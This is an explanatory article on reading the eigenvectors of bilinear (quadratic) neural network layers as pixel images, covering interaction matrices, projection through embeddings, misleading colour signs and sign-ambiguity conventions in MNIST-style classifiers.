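# Reading the eigenvectors of quadratic neural networks as images

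## Quadratic networks and their interaction matrices

A quadratic network is a neural network whose outputs are second-degree polynomials of its inputs, so that each output is a weighted sum of products of two input values. When the inputs are the pixels of an image, linear algebra can turn the network's weights into a set of pictures for each output, without running the network on any data. These pictures are meant to show which arrangements of pixels raise or lower a classifier's score for, say, a handwritten 3 or a pair of trousers.

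Most neural networks do not allow this. A typical layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W and then passes each resulting number through a fixed nonlinear function, often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, attributes the difficulty to this nonlinear function. The output of a ReLU layer equals Wx multiplied, element by element, by a vector m(x) of ones and zeros that marks which entries of Wx are positive. In general, the only way to find m(x) is to run the input through the layer, so an explanation that relies on m(x) is circular because it starts from the result of the computation it should explain.

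A bilinear layer replaces m(x) with a second linear map. It computes (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where W and V are weight matrices and ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication, and it has no other nonlinearity. Each factor is linear in x, so their product is quadratic.

The layer predates the interest in interpreting it. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) traces it to Dauphin and co-authors, who in 2016 introduced the gated linear unit, a product of two linear maps, one of them passed through a sigmoid. They also suggested omitting the sigmoid, called the result "bilinear" and credited it to Mnih and Hinton (2007). Shazeer tried such layers in transformers, the architecture of current language models. At the size he tested, about 120 million parameters, they did at least as well per parameter as ReLU layers, according to Sharkey, who took this as a reason to study them seriously.

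Sharkey's note is theoretical and involves no trained networks. It shows that a bilinear layer's outputs are sums of pairwise interactions between input features. Sharkey hopes that researchers might one day infer a model's behaviour without running it, and suggests several ways to study the weights, such as looking at the largest coefficients, but leaves open whether any of them will work. A year later, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) introduced the eigenvector method in *Weight-based Decomposition*, a workshop paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, and applied it to small image classifiers and a small language model. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024), which Sharkey co-authored, gives a fuller account and appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025.

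### From one hidden unit to an interaction matrix

A bilinear layer consists of hidden units, and each unit has its own row w of W and its own row v of V. The unit's output is the product of two dot products, which a little rearranging turns into a matrix expression:

(w·x)(v·x) = (xᵀw)(vᵀx) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

The first step holds because a dot product is the same in either order, and the second moves the brackets. The middle factor, wvᵀ, is a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is wᵢvⱼ. The expression equals the sum of wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs of inputs, so each entry of the matrix is the unit's weight on one product of two inputs.

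For example, in a network with two input pixels, a unit with w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), which is x₁² − x₂². Its matrix wvᵀ has the rows (1, −1) and (1, −1). These four entries are the coefficients in x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂x₁ − x₂², where the two middle terms cancel.

Real networks combine many hidden units into each output. The combination is linear, so an output direction u, with one number uₖ for each hidden unit k, is enough to describe it:

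Σₖ uₖ(wₖ·x)(vₖ·x) = xᵀ(Σₖ uₖwₖvₖᵀ)x

The matrix for the output is the same weighted sum of the matrices for the units. Stacked together, the unit matrices form a three-dimensional array of numbers (a third-order tensor), and u gives the weights that combine them into a single matrix. The direction u need not belong to a single class. To study how a digit classifier distinguishes a 3 from an 8, for example, one subtracts the matrix for 8 from the matrix for 3 and analyses the difference.

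One more simplification remains. Any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part, S = ½(M + Mᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, A = ½(M − Mᵀ), for which Aᵀ = −A. The antisymmetric part never affects the output. Since xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, and so

xᵀAx = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx

Only zero equals its own negative. The reason is plain enough in terms of pixels: x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same product, so only the total of their two weights matters, and symmetrising shares that total equally between them. What is left is the interaction matrix of the output direction u:

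Q = ½ Σₖ uₖ(wₖvₖᵀ + vₖwₖᵀ)

Terminology varies between papers. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) has the same construction but uses "interaction matrix" only for the matrix wvᵀ of a single unit and calls the weighted sum a "task-specific interaction operator".

Replacing an interaction matrix with its symmetric part does not change any output, because the antisymmetric part contributes nothing. The original matrix need not be symmetric, however, as the two-pixel matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, −1) shows. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, restate the derivation but wrongly infer that the original matrix is symmetric because the antisymmetric contribution vanishes. The formula they go on to use is correct once the matrix has been replaced by its symmetric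 part.

The unsymmetrised two-pixel matrix has zero as its only eigenvalue, and all its eigenvectors lie along (1, 1). Someone who ran a standard eigenvalue routine on it would conclude that the unit does nothing. The matrix's symmetric part has the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), which show that the unit computes x₁² − x₂².

### Eigenvectors as an exact rewriting

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches, shrinks or reverses without turning it, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. The spectral theorem guarantees that a real symmetric matrix with d rows has d eigenvectors of length one, all at right angles to each other, with real eigenvalues. Write v₁, v₂ and so on for these eigenvectors (the letter no longer stands for a row of V) and λ₁, λ₂ and so on for their eigenvalues. Then

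Q = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ

and putting x on both sides gives the formula on which all the pictures rest:

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

Each eigenvector contributes its eigenvalue times the square of its dot product with the input, and the output is the sum of these contributions. Pearce and colleagues call each contribution the activation of its eigenvector. Because the dot product is squared, an eigenvector can only add to the output if its eigenvalue is positive and only subtract from it if its eigenvalue is negative, whatever the signs of the eigenvector's entries.

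In the two-pixel example, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1 and the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the formula gives 1·x₁² − 1·x₂², as it should. The unit compares the squared brightness of one pixel with that of the other. Neither eigenvector is a row of the weights. Drawn as pictures, the weight rows are one patch of even brightness and one with a contrast between its two pixels, and someone looking at them might wrongly suppose that the unit detects those two things.

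The same happens for any single hidden unit. Its interaction matrix has at most two eigenvalues other than zero:

½(w·v + |w||v|) and ½(w·v − |w||v|)

Here |w| and |v| are the lengths of the two rows. If both rows are scaled to length one, the eigenvectors point along their sum and their difference. For w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), the dot product is 0 and the lengths multiply to 2, which gives eigenvalues of 1 and −1 again. The first eigenvalue is never negative and the second is never positive, so a hidden unit usually contributes one pattern that adds and one that subtracts. If the two rows are parallel, one eigenvalue is zero and the unit reduces to a single squared dot product.

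With more than one unit, the eigenvectors belong to the output rather than to individual units. Suppose a second unit, with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), computes x₁x₂. An output that adds this unit to the first has an interaction matrix with the rows (1, ½) and (½, −1). Its eigenvalues are about 1.12 and −1.12, and both eigenvectors are rotated about 13 degrees from the pixel axes. An output that subtracts the second unit from the first uses the same hidden units and has the same eigenvalues, but its eigenvectors are rotated 13 degrees the other way.

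The layer was already a sum of separate terms, one for each hidden unit, but the eigenvector terms differ from these in two ways. First, each eigenvector term involves one direction in the input, while each hidden unit involves two. Second, the rows of different hidden units overlap, so a single feature of the image can excite many units at once, some of which raise the output while others lower it, and the effects may largely cancel. This can't happen with eigenvectors of the same interaction matrix because they are at right angles, so an input that lies along one has no component along any other.

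There are no cross terms because the eigenvectors are orthogonal. The input can be written as a combination of eigenvectors, x = Σᵢ cᵢvᵢ, where cᵢ is the dot product vᵢ·x. Multiplying out xᵀQx then gives a term cᵢcⱼλⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ) for every pair, and the last factor is zero unless i and j are the same. In the original coordinates, every input interacts with every other, so the effect of one input depends on the values of all the rest. An interaction matrix with 300 rows has 45,150 distinct entries. The eigenvector form has 300 terms, and the contribution of each doesn't depend on the others.

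The rewriting is exact, so the sum of all the terms equals the layer's output along u for every input, including images unlike anything in the training data. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues stress this as an advantage over sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that trains a second network to re-express the activity of the first as a small number of features. A sparse autoencoder leaves part of that activity unexplained and depends on the data it was fitted to, whereas the eigenvectors are computed from the weights.

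The guarantee covers only the arithmetic, so an eigenvector can be part of an exact formula without resembling anything a person would recognise. It also applies to one output direction at a time. The eigenvectors for the digit 3 are at right angles to each other, but they generally overlap with those for the digit 8, so the same strokes can affect several scores. The guarantee no longer holds once someone discards the terms with small eigenvalues to shorten the explanation, and the quality of that approximation has to be tested by experiment. Biases, the constants that many networks add to Wx and Vx, are less of an obstacle because appending a fixed 1 to the input absorbs them.

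### The digit and clothing classifiers

The networks are trained on two public image datasets. MNIST, which LeCun and co-authors introduced in 1998, contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) introduced a harder replacement in the same format, with ten classes of clothing and accessories from the online shop Zalando, such as trousers, sandals and coats.

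The standard classifier for both has three parts:

- an embedding, which is a linear map E from the 784 pixel values p to a shorter vector x = Ep;
- one bilinear layer, which computes (Wx) ⊙ (Vx);
- a classification head, a linear map from the hidden units to ten scores, one for each class.

The class with the highest score is the network's answer. In the workshop paper, the embedded vector has 300 entries and the bilinear layer has 300 hidden units. Pearce and colleagues left out biases and normalisation layers (steps that rescale the numbers between layers) to make analysis easier, after finding in early experiments that neither improved such shallow networks. They also added random noise during training and penalised large weights. The networks classified about 98 per cent of the validation digits correctly. The ICLR paper uses the same three-part design, and its spectrum for the digit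 5 has 512 eigenvalues.

Each row of the head has one number for each hidden unit, which makes it an output direction. The row for the digit 3 gives an interaction matrix Q for the digit 3, and the score for a 3 is

(Ep)ᵀQ(Ep)

Without biases, each class's score has no constant or linear part. An image with every pixel at zero therefore scores zero for all ten classes, and doubling every pixel value multiplies all ten scores by four, which leaves their order unchanged.

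A network of width 300 therefore has ten interaction matrices and 3,000 eigenvectors, 300 for each class. Each eigenvector is a list of 300 numbers in the embedding space, and none of those numbers corresponds to a pixel. To see an eigenvector as an image, one first has to map it back through the embedding to pixel space.

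## Turning an eigenvector into an image

The bilinear layer receives the embedded vector x = Ep, and an eigenvector v affects the score only through the dot product v·x. Moving the brackets turns this into a dot product with the image itself:

v·(Ep) = vᵀEp = (Eᵀv)·p

The projected pattern of the eigenvector v is g = Eᵀv, which has 784 entries, one for each pixel. Column j of E is the embedded vector of an image in which pixel j is one and all other pixels are zero. Entry j of g is the dot product of v with that column, so it measures how far brightening pixel j moves the embedded image along v.

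### The procedure

Pearce and colleagues use this projection for the pictures in both of their 2024 papers. For a digit classifier, the whole procedure is as follows:

1. Choose an output direction u, such as the one for the digit 3.
2. Form the symmetric interaction matrix Q for u.
3. Compute the eigenvalues λᵢ of Q and its eigenvectors vᵢ of length one, and sort them by the absolute value of λᵢ.
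4. Multiply each eigenvector by the transpose of the embedding: gᵢ = Eᵀvᵢ.
5. Arrange the 784 entries of gᵢ in 28 rows of 28, in the same order that turned the images into vectors.
6. Colour the result on a scale that runs from −m to m, where m is the largest absolute value in gᵢ. Positive entries are blue and negative entries red.

With the projected patterns in place of the eigenvectors, the formula for the score becomes

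score = Σᵢ λᵢ(gᵢ·p)²

This is still exact for every image, because the projection only regroups the same multiplications. Anyone who writes the code can test it by checking that the sum matches the network's score on a few images, up to rounding. The test would catch a missing symmetrisation in step 2, but not a mistake in step 5, because the display order of the entries doesn't affect the sum.

The colour scale has to be symmetric about zero so that pixels with an entry of zero, which contribute nothing to the dot product, get the neutral colour. A scale stretched from the smallest entry to the largest would generally give the neutral colour to some other value and tint the pixels that have no weight. Blue and red can be swapped throughout the image, since −v is as good an eigenvector as v.

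Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bilinear Decomposition*, a web page about the ICLR paper, that the interaction matrix is hard to visualise for images, whereas its eigenvectors are easy to draw. Written in terms of pixels, the matrix has 784 rows and 307,720 distinct entries, each of which belongs to a pair of pixels rather than to a place in the image.

Projecting eigenvectors to pixels also makes it possible to compare different networks, because the networks share the same pixels, whereas the 300 coordinates of one network's embedding have no counterparts in another's. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues therefore project the eigenvectors of networks of different widths to pixels before measuring their similarity.

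### Changes in length and angle

The eigenvectors of Q have length one and are at right angles, but their projected patterns generally have neither property. The dot product of two patterns is

gᵢ·gⱼ = vᵢᵀ(EEᵀ)vⱼ

The patterns are guaranteed to stay orthogonal and equal in length only if EEᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning the rows of E are orthogonal and equally long. The training of these classifiers doesn't enforce this.

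Unequal lengths can reverse the ranking of the eigenvectors. Take two pixels and an embedding with two entries, and let

Q = diag(2, 1) and E = diag(1, 2)

where diag(a, b) is the matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvectors are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 2, and (0, 1), with eigenvalue 1, so the first pixel seems to matter twice as much as the second. However, the embedding doubles the second pixel before the bilinear layer receives it. The projected patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the score is 2p₁² + 4p₂². In terms of pixels, the matrix is diag(2, 4), and the second pixel matters twice as much as the first.

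An eigenvalue therefore measures a term's strength relative to lengths in the embedding space. The corresponding measure for pixels is λ|g|², the amount the term adds to the score of an image with length one and the same shape as g. In the example, this is 2 for the first pattern and 4 for the second.

This also affects truncation. According to the ICLR paper, keeping the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues gives the best approximation to Q for a given number of terms. This approximation is best for the entries of Q, but it may not be the best for images. In the example, this truncation would keep 2p₁² and drop 4p₂².

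The pictures can mislead in the same way, because a long pattern and a short one look equally strong if each has its own colour scale, as in step 6. One remedy is to draw √|λ| g instead of g and use a single scale for all the pictures. Each term of the score is then plus or minus the square of the drawn pattern's dot product with the image.

Even λ|g|² describes an ideal image, not the images a network usually processes. For one set of pictures in the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues instead ranked the positive eigenvectors by mean activation. This favours patterns that resemble a whole digit, because they overlap more with the inputs. The eigenvector with the highest mean activation often had the largest or second-largest eigenvalue. This suggests that ranking by eigenvalue was roughly right at the top of the list in those networks, but it is little evidence about the order further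 down.

A second example shows the loss of right angles. Let

Q = diag(1, −1) and E = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

where the inner brackets are the rows of E. The eigenvectors are again (1, 0) and (0, 1), now with eigenvalues 1 and −1. Their projected patterns are (1, 1) and (0, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, and the score is

(p₁ + p₂)² − p₂² = p₁² + 2p₁p₂

An image with only the second pixel bright scores exactly zero, although the negative eigenvalue beside the pattern (0, 1) suggests that it would lower the score. The negative term subtracts 1, but the image also overlaps with the positive pattern, which adds 1. There is still no term in the sum that contains a product of two patterns, but an image shaped like one pattern can now activate others.

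### Projecting first and decomposing second

The alternative is to convert the interaction matrix to pixels before finding eigenvectors. The score (Ep)ᵀQ(Ep) equals pᵀ(EᵀQE)p, and the pixel matrix EᵀQE is symmetric and has its own eigenvectors. compinterp's *Bilinear*, a documentation page for a software library, describes a function called "fold" that multiplies a chosen matrix into both input matrices of a bilinear layer. Folding in E changes the layer's weights W and V to WE and VE, which give the pixel matrix as their interaction matrix.

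The two orders generally give different pictures. In the second example above, the pixel matrix is [[1, 1], [1, 0]]. Its eigenvalues are about 1.62 and −0.62, and its eigenvectors are about (0.85, 0.53) and (0.53, −0.85). Neither eigenvector points along (1, 1) or (0, 1). The terms from either set of patterns add up to exactly p₁² + 2p₁p₂, so exactness is no reason to prefer one set over the other.

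The eigenvectors of the pixel matrix, unlike the projected patterns, show which images of a fixed length raise or lower the score most. The eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue is the optimal stimulus if pixels are allowed to be negative, which real pixels cannot be. In the example, an image of length one along (0.85, 0.53) scores 1.62, while one along the projected pattern (1, 1) scores only 1.5. The eigenvectors of the pixel matrix are at right angles in pixel space, and their eigenvalues rank them correctly for images of equal length. They depend only on the scores the network gives to images, not on how its weights split the computation between the embedding and the bilinear layer.

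Decomposing before projecting to pixels shows how the bilinear layer combines the vectors it receives. Each projected pattern then shows only the pixel weights that the network applies when it takes the dot product of the embedded image with that eigenvector. This order is natural for studying the embedding as a part of the network or comparing patterns with other directions in the embedding space. The pictures in the papers by Pearce and colleagues are made this way, so they should not be read as optimal stimuli. Work on natural image patches uses a similar step back to pixels, with principal components in place of the embedding.

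The two methods partly agree. If the rows of E are linearly independent, then by Sylvester's law of inertia the pixel matrix has as many positive eigenvalues as Q and as many negative ones, and the rest are zero. If EEᵀ is a multiple of the identity, each projected pattern is itself an eigenvector of the pixel matrix, and the nonzero eigenvalues are those of Q multiplied by a common factor. Computing time is not a serious consideration for either method, since an ordinary computer can decompose a matrix with 784 rows in a moment.

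### Missing directions and dark pixels

An embedding that turns 784 pixels into 300 numbers must map many different images to the same vector. It sends at least 484 independent directions in pixel space to zero, and in a network of width 512 the embedding sends at least 272 to zero. Adding any combination n of these directions to an image p leaves all ten scores unchanged, because E(p + n) = Ep.

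The pictures have no component in these directions. Every projected pattern is a weighted sum of the rows of E, as is every eigenvector of the pixel matrix with a nonzero eigenvalue, and the missing directions are at right angles to all of those rows. A complete set of pictures for all ten digits would therefore span at most 300 of the 784 dimensions.

An embedding can ignore a direction in pixel space even when it uses every pixel. Suppose an embedding has the single entry p₁ + p₂. Both pixels affect the score and have equal weight in the projected pattern, but moving brightness from one to the other doesn't change the score. Limits on pixel values rule out some of these changes for a given image, since a black pixel can't become darker. A blank area in a single picture means only that one eigenvector gives those pixels no weight, and other eigenvectors may give them a lot.

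Some of the colours in a pattern carry no information about the training data. Training changes the weights in column j of E in proportion to the brightness of pixel j. If that pixel is dark in every training image, as pixels in the corners tend to be, the data never change its column, and the pattern shows what is left of the column's random initial weights. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, shrinks them only gradually. With the settings in the ICLR paper (a learning rate that starts at 0.001 and falls along a cosine curve, a weight decay of 1.0 and batches of 2,048 images), decay alone would reduce them to about three-quarters of their initial size after 20 passes through the data and to just under a quarter after 100. Pearce and colleagues add noise to the inputs, which slightly brightens or darkens every pixel and so gives these columns a training signal. The noise also helps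 with the artefacts at the borders of some patterns.

The same problem affects combinations of pixels. Suppose two pixels are equally bright in every training image, and call their shared value in a given image s. The detectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (2, −1) all return s on these images and differ only when the two pixels are unequal, so the training data don't determine which one a network learns. If it learns (2, −1), the second pixel appears in red, even though it is as bright as the first in every training image.

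### Detectors and what they detect

The dot product g·p is a linear measurement of the image. The projected pattern g is the detector, the list of numbers by which the network multiplies the pixels. A picture of the detector can differ from a picture of what it detects, even when the training data fully determine the detector.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same confusion in brain research. Neuroscientists often train a linear classifier on recordings from many sensors, draw its weights as a map and conclude that the regions with large weights are involved in the task. Haufe and colleagues call the weights an extraction filter and the way the signal appears in the sensors an activation pattern. Despite its name, a projected pattern is a filter in their terms.

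Their simplest example has two channels, which can just as well be two pixels. Suppose that the first pixel records a pen stroke s plus a background glare d, while the second records only the glare:

p₁ = s + d and p₂ = d

The difference p₁ − p₂ recovers the stroke exactly, so the detector is (1, −1). A quadratic network could use it to compute the score (p₁ − p₂)² = s². The pixel matrix is then [[1, −1], [−1, 1]], and its only nonzero eigenvalue is 2, with an eigenvector along (1, −1). The picture shows one blue pixel and one red pixel of equal strength. The second pixel contains no information about the stroke, and the network uses it only to subtract the glare. A reader who didn't know this might wrongly conclude from the picture that the class has a stroke in one place and a gap in the other.

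An irrelevant channel can also have a larger positive weight than a relevant one. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the averages of two classes differ only in the first channel. The second channel has a correlation of just 0.04 with the class, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. Haufe and colleagues conclude that neither the size nor the sign of a filter weight shows how a channel is related to the thing being detected.

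In a linear model, a single filter w can be converted into an activation pattern, which is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one channel and the filter's output. In the glare example, if the stroke and the glare vary independently, the pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly leaves out the second pixel.

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated recordings from an 8-by-8 grid of sensors. The recordings contained a signal, a stronger distractor that overlapped with it in one corner, and noise. Over 100 datasets, the converted patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true signal pattern, while the filter of an ordinary linear classifier reached only 0.44. Penalizing the weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. But the penalized filters still had large weights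 in a corner where only the distractor was present, so a cleaner-looking filter does not necessarily show the signal accurately.

When there are several detectors, their overlap also matters. If there are as many independent detectors as pixels, inverting the matrix of detectors gives an image for each detector that activates only that detector. In the second example above, the detectors (1, 1) and (0, 1) have the corresponding images (1, 0) and (−1, 1). An image with only the first pixel bright therefore activates only the detector whose picture shows both pixels. Pearce and colleagues use a related inverse to construct images that target a chosen eigenvector. Haufe and colleagues show that when there are fewer detectors than pixels, the conversion generally requires the covariance of the data, and the standard pseudoinverse of the detectors does not give the same answer.

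Their proof covers linear models, although they say that nonlinear ones have the same difficulty. It applies unchanged to one part of a quadratic network, because g·p is linear and the network squares it only afterwards. One could therefore multiply each projected pattern by the covariance matrix of the training images and draw the result next to the original. The new picture would depend on a dataset, so it would lose the main advantage of working from the weights alone. Neighbouring pixels in images of handwriting tend to be bright or dark together, so the two pictures may well differ. They would match if the pixels were uncorrelated and equally variable. Independent noise during training moves the inputs closer to that condition, which may partly explain why detectors trained with noise look more like digits.

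Looking at the images that activate a detector most is a more direct way to find out what it detects. The workshop paper shows the three most strongly activating inputs beside each pattern. For the first positive eigenvector of the digit 1, all three are images of the digit 4. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to many samples at once in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. They study quadratic features of the activity inside neural networks, and they plot each sample as a point in the three-dimensional space that a feature's eigenvectors span, instead of drawing the eigenvectors. The plot shows how the data are distributed along the directions the feature measures, which a picture of the weights cannot show.

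## What the signs in a pattern mean

Each term of a class's score, λ(g·p)², comes with an eigenvalue that is positive or negative and a picture in blue and red. Anyone who wants to know whether a stroke counts for or against the digit 3 has to keep three things apart:

- The sign of the eigenvalue λ determines whether the term raises or lowers the score.
- The pattern sign is the colour of a single pixel, blue for a positive entry of g and red for a negative one.
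- The evidence for a class is the effect of the term on the network's answer for a particular image, which also depends on the scores of the other nine classes.

Swapping blue and red throughout a picture replaces the eigenvector v with −v and changes nothing in the network. The interaction matrix and the score of every image stay the same because (−v)(−v)ᵀ = vvᵀ. The eigenvalue also keeps its sign, since Qv = λv implies Q(−v) = λ(−v).

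### A four-pixel example

Suppose an image has four pixels, the embedding leaves them unchanged, and one eigenvector of the interaction matrix is

v = (½, ½, −½, −½)

The picture of the eigenvector has two blue pixels followed by two red ones. The table gives the eigenvector's contribution to the scores of four images, first with an eigenvalue of 1 and then with −1.

| Image x | v·x | Term if λ = 1 | Term if λ = −1 |
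|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, ½, ½) | ½ | ¼ | −¼ |

An image that matches only the blue pixels gets the same contribution as one that matches only the red pixels. An evenly bright image gets none, because its overlap with the blue pixels cancels its overlap with the red ones. If the red pixels are at half brightness, a quarter of the full contribution remains.

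The picture is the same for both eigenvalues. When λ is −1, an image that matches either the blue pixels or the red pixels loses a point. Replacing v with −v would reverse the signs in the second column and leave the last two columns unchanged.

The colours still carry information, which becomes visible when one multiplies out the square:

(v·x)² = ¼(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)²

When the eigenvalue is positive, two pixels of the same colour reinforce each other because their product has a positive weight, and two pixels of different colours work against each other because their product has a negative weight. The picture shows how the detector divides the pixels into two groups, but which group is drawn in blue is arbitrary, because reversing the sign of v swaps the colours without changing the weights.

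In both of their papers, Pearce and colleagues compare this behaviour to XOR, the logical operation "one or the other, but not both". If the first two pixels have brightness a and the last two have brightness b, the term with eigenvalue 1 is (a − b)². When a and b can only be 0 or 1, this is exactly XOR, because the result is 1 if exactly one pair is bright and 0 if both or neither are. In general, the behaviour is only XOR-like because real pixels also take values in between and the two colours in a real pattern seldom have equal weight. The clothing classifiers rely on the same behaviour to detect edges.

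In the four-pixel example with λ = 1, an image that is bright only in the red pixels gets the highest score possible for pixels between 0 and 1. Reading red as evidence against the class is therefore a mistake. It is a common one among people who have seen a linear classifier's weights drawn as an image, because brightening a pixel with a negative weight always lowers a linear classifier's score.

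In the ICLR paper, Pearce and colleagues examined a network on a task from an interpretability challenge. The network has to answer "True" if an image resembles either a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative, and "False" otherwise. They decomposed the True output minus the False output and found one large positive eigenvalue. The blue part of its pattern matches the handwritten 1 and the red part matches the negative, so both count towards "True". Someone who took the red part as evidence for "False" would be making the same mistake, and would miss half of what the network had learned. The four-pixel detector also responds to both a pattern and its negative, since (0, 0, 1, 1) is the negative of (1, 1, 0, 0).

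### When red pixels do lower the score

There is a good defence of the signed reading, provided it comes with a condition. The gradient of a term gives the effect of a small change in each input:

gradient of λ(v·x)² = 2λ(v·x)v

For pixels, g replaces v and p replaces x. The gradient contains the dot product v·x unsquared, so the effect of brightening a red pixel depends on the sign of v·x. If λ and v·x are both positive, the gradient has the same signs as the pattern, so brightening a blue pixel raises the term and brightening a red pixel lowers it, as in a linear classifier.

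The fourth pixel in the example, which is red, can increase or decrease the term when λ = 1. Adding it to the image (1, 1, 0, 0) moves v·x from 1 to ½, which reduces the term from 1 to ¼. Adding it to the image (0, 0, 1, 0) moves v·x from −½ to −1, which increases the term from ¼ to 1.

| Eigenvalue | Image mainly matches | Brightening a blue pixel | Brightening a red pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Blue | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
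| Positive | Red | Lowers the score | Raises the score |
| Negative | Blue | Lowers the score | Raises the score |
| Negative | Red | Raises the score | Lowers the score |

An image "mainly matches blue" when v·x is positive and "mainly matches red" when it is negative. The table describes the contribution of a single term, and the same pixel can have other effects through other terms. When v·x = 0, the term's gradient is zero, so small changes to the image have almost no effect on the term.

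The gradient describes only small changes. For the faint image (½, ½, 0, 0), v·x is ½ and the term is ¼. Brightening the red pixels to ½ reduces the term to zero, as the signed reading predicts. Brightening them further, to 1, takes v·x to −½ and brings the term back to ¼.

This turning point limits how a network can use red pixels to reject a rival class. Suppose images of the class look like (1, 1, 0, 0) and images of a rival look like (1, 1, 1, 1), much as an 8 contains strokes that a 3 lacks. The detector (½, ½, −½, −½) produces a term of 1 for the class and 0 for the rival. In a linear classifier, doubling the red weights would lower the rival's score further. Here, doubling them changes the rival's dot product to −1, whose square is 1, so the term no longer distinguishes the two. For a positive term, red pixels lower a rival's score most when they bring its dot product to zero. Biases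 can change this because they add a linear part to the score, which breaks the symmetry between matching blue and matching red.

### Choosing the sign and checking the choice

The sign a computer returns for an eigenvector is a by-product of the algorithm. *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* (2022) reports that the standard Python libraries NumPy and SciPy tend to return different signs for the eigenvectors of the same symmetric matrix, although each library's default routine gives the same answer every time. *Denoising Functional Maps* (2025), a paper on matching three-dimensional shapes, notes that n eigenvectors allow 2ⁿ combinations of signs. One digit in a network of width 300 therefore has 2³⁰⁰ equally correct sets of pictures.

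The problem is old in data analysis. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, demonstrated it with eigenfaces, the main directions of variation in a collection of face photographs. They repeatedly drew 200 photographs at random from 265 and computed the first three eigenfaces each time. In some runs the second eigenface, and occasionally the third, came out as a photographic negative. They also noted that MATLAB's usual routine gives an all-negative first vector for any table of positive numbers, which points away from all the data it represents.

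Some people make the largest entry of each eigenvector positive. This gives consistent signs for a single matrix but, as Bro and colleagues object, doesn't help with interpretation. Another method compares the eigenvector v with a fixed reference vector a, called an anchor. If a·v isn't zero, exactly one of v and −v has a positive dot product with a, and *Adaptive Kernel Selection for Kernelized Diffusion Maps* (2026) proves that this vector is also the closer of the two to a. The average image of a digit could serve as an anchor for that digit's patterns.

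In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues choose the sign that makes the blue part of each pattern resemble the images with the highest activations. The gradient makes this a sensible choice when the eigenvalue is positive. Since v·x is positive for those images, blue pixels raise the term and red pixels lower it, as most readers would expect. When the eigenvalue is negative, blue pixels lower the term and red pixels raise it, because the term most reduces the scores of images that resemble the blue part.

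A sign convention also matters when comparing networks, because v and −v are the same detector but have a cosine similarity of −1. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra*, by Abohwo and Mosen, compares eigenvectors from a bilinear layer with those from a layer that has a different activation function, and reports average similarities of at least 0.95 for the most important ones. The paper does not state a sign convention, but averages this high are possible only if the signs agreed in every run or the calculation ignored them.

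Choosing a sign from the top images doesn't show that the signed reading applies to the rest. Checking this requires the distribution of v·x over real images, which is easy to compute. If nearly all the images with large activations have positive v·x, the signed reading fairly describes how the network uses the term on those data. If large groups fall on both sides of zero, the picture contains two features and the signed reading is wrong for one of them. The workshop paper shows three top images beside each pattern, which are enough to choose a sign but too few to reveal a second group.

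The rule that Bro and colleagues propose for choosing signs can also summarise this distribution. Applied to a projected pattern, it sums (g·p)² over the images with a positive dot product, subtracts the same sum over the images with a negative one, and reverses the pattern if the result is negative. These squares are the eigenvector activations apart from the factor λ, so the rule compares the total activation from images that match blue with the total from images that match red. If 95 per cent of the total comes from one side, a signed reading does little harm. If the split is close to even, the choice of sign is nearly arbitrary, as Bro and colleagues acknowledge for data that point equally in all directions. Such a split is also a reason to look for two features.

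It is best to make the comparison separately for each class. If a detector gives every 1 a dot product of 2 and every 7 a dot product of −2, the distribution for 1s alone would support the signed reading. But the term adds the same amount to the scores of both digits, so it cannot separate them.

In raw MNIST images, background pixels are zero and ink pixels are positive, so a pattern with only blue pixels has a dot product of zero or more with every image, and no second group can exist. A pattern with both colours can have dot products of either sign, but a second group appears only if some real images overlap more with the red pixels than with the blue ones. The negative of an image, −p, gets the same score as p, but it is not a valid raw MNIST image, so this symmetry alone does not put real images on both sides of zero.

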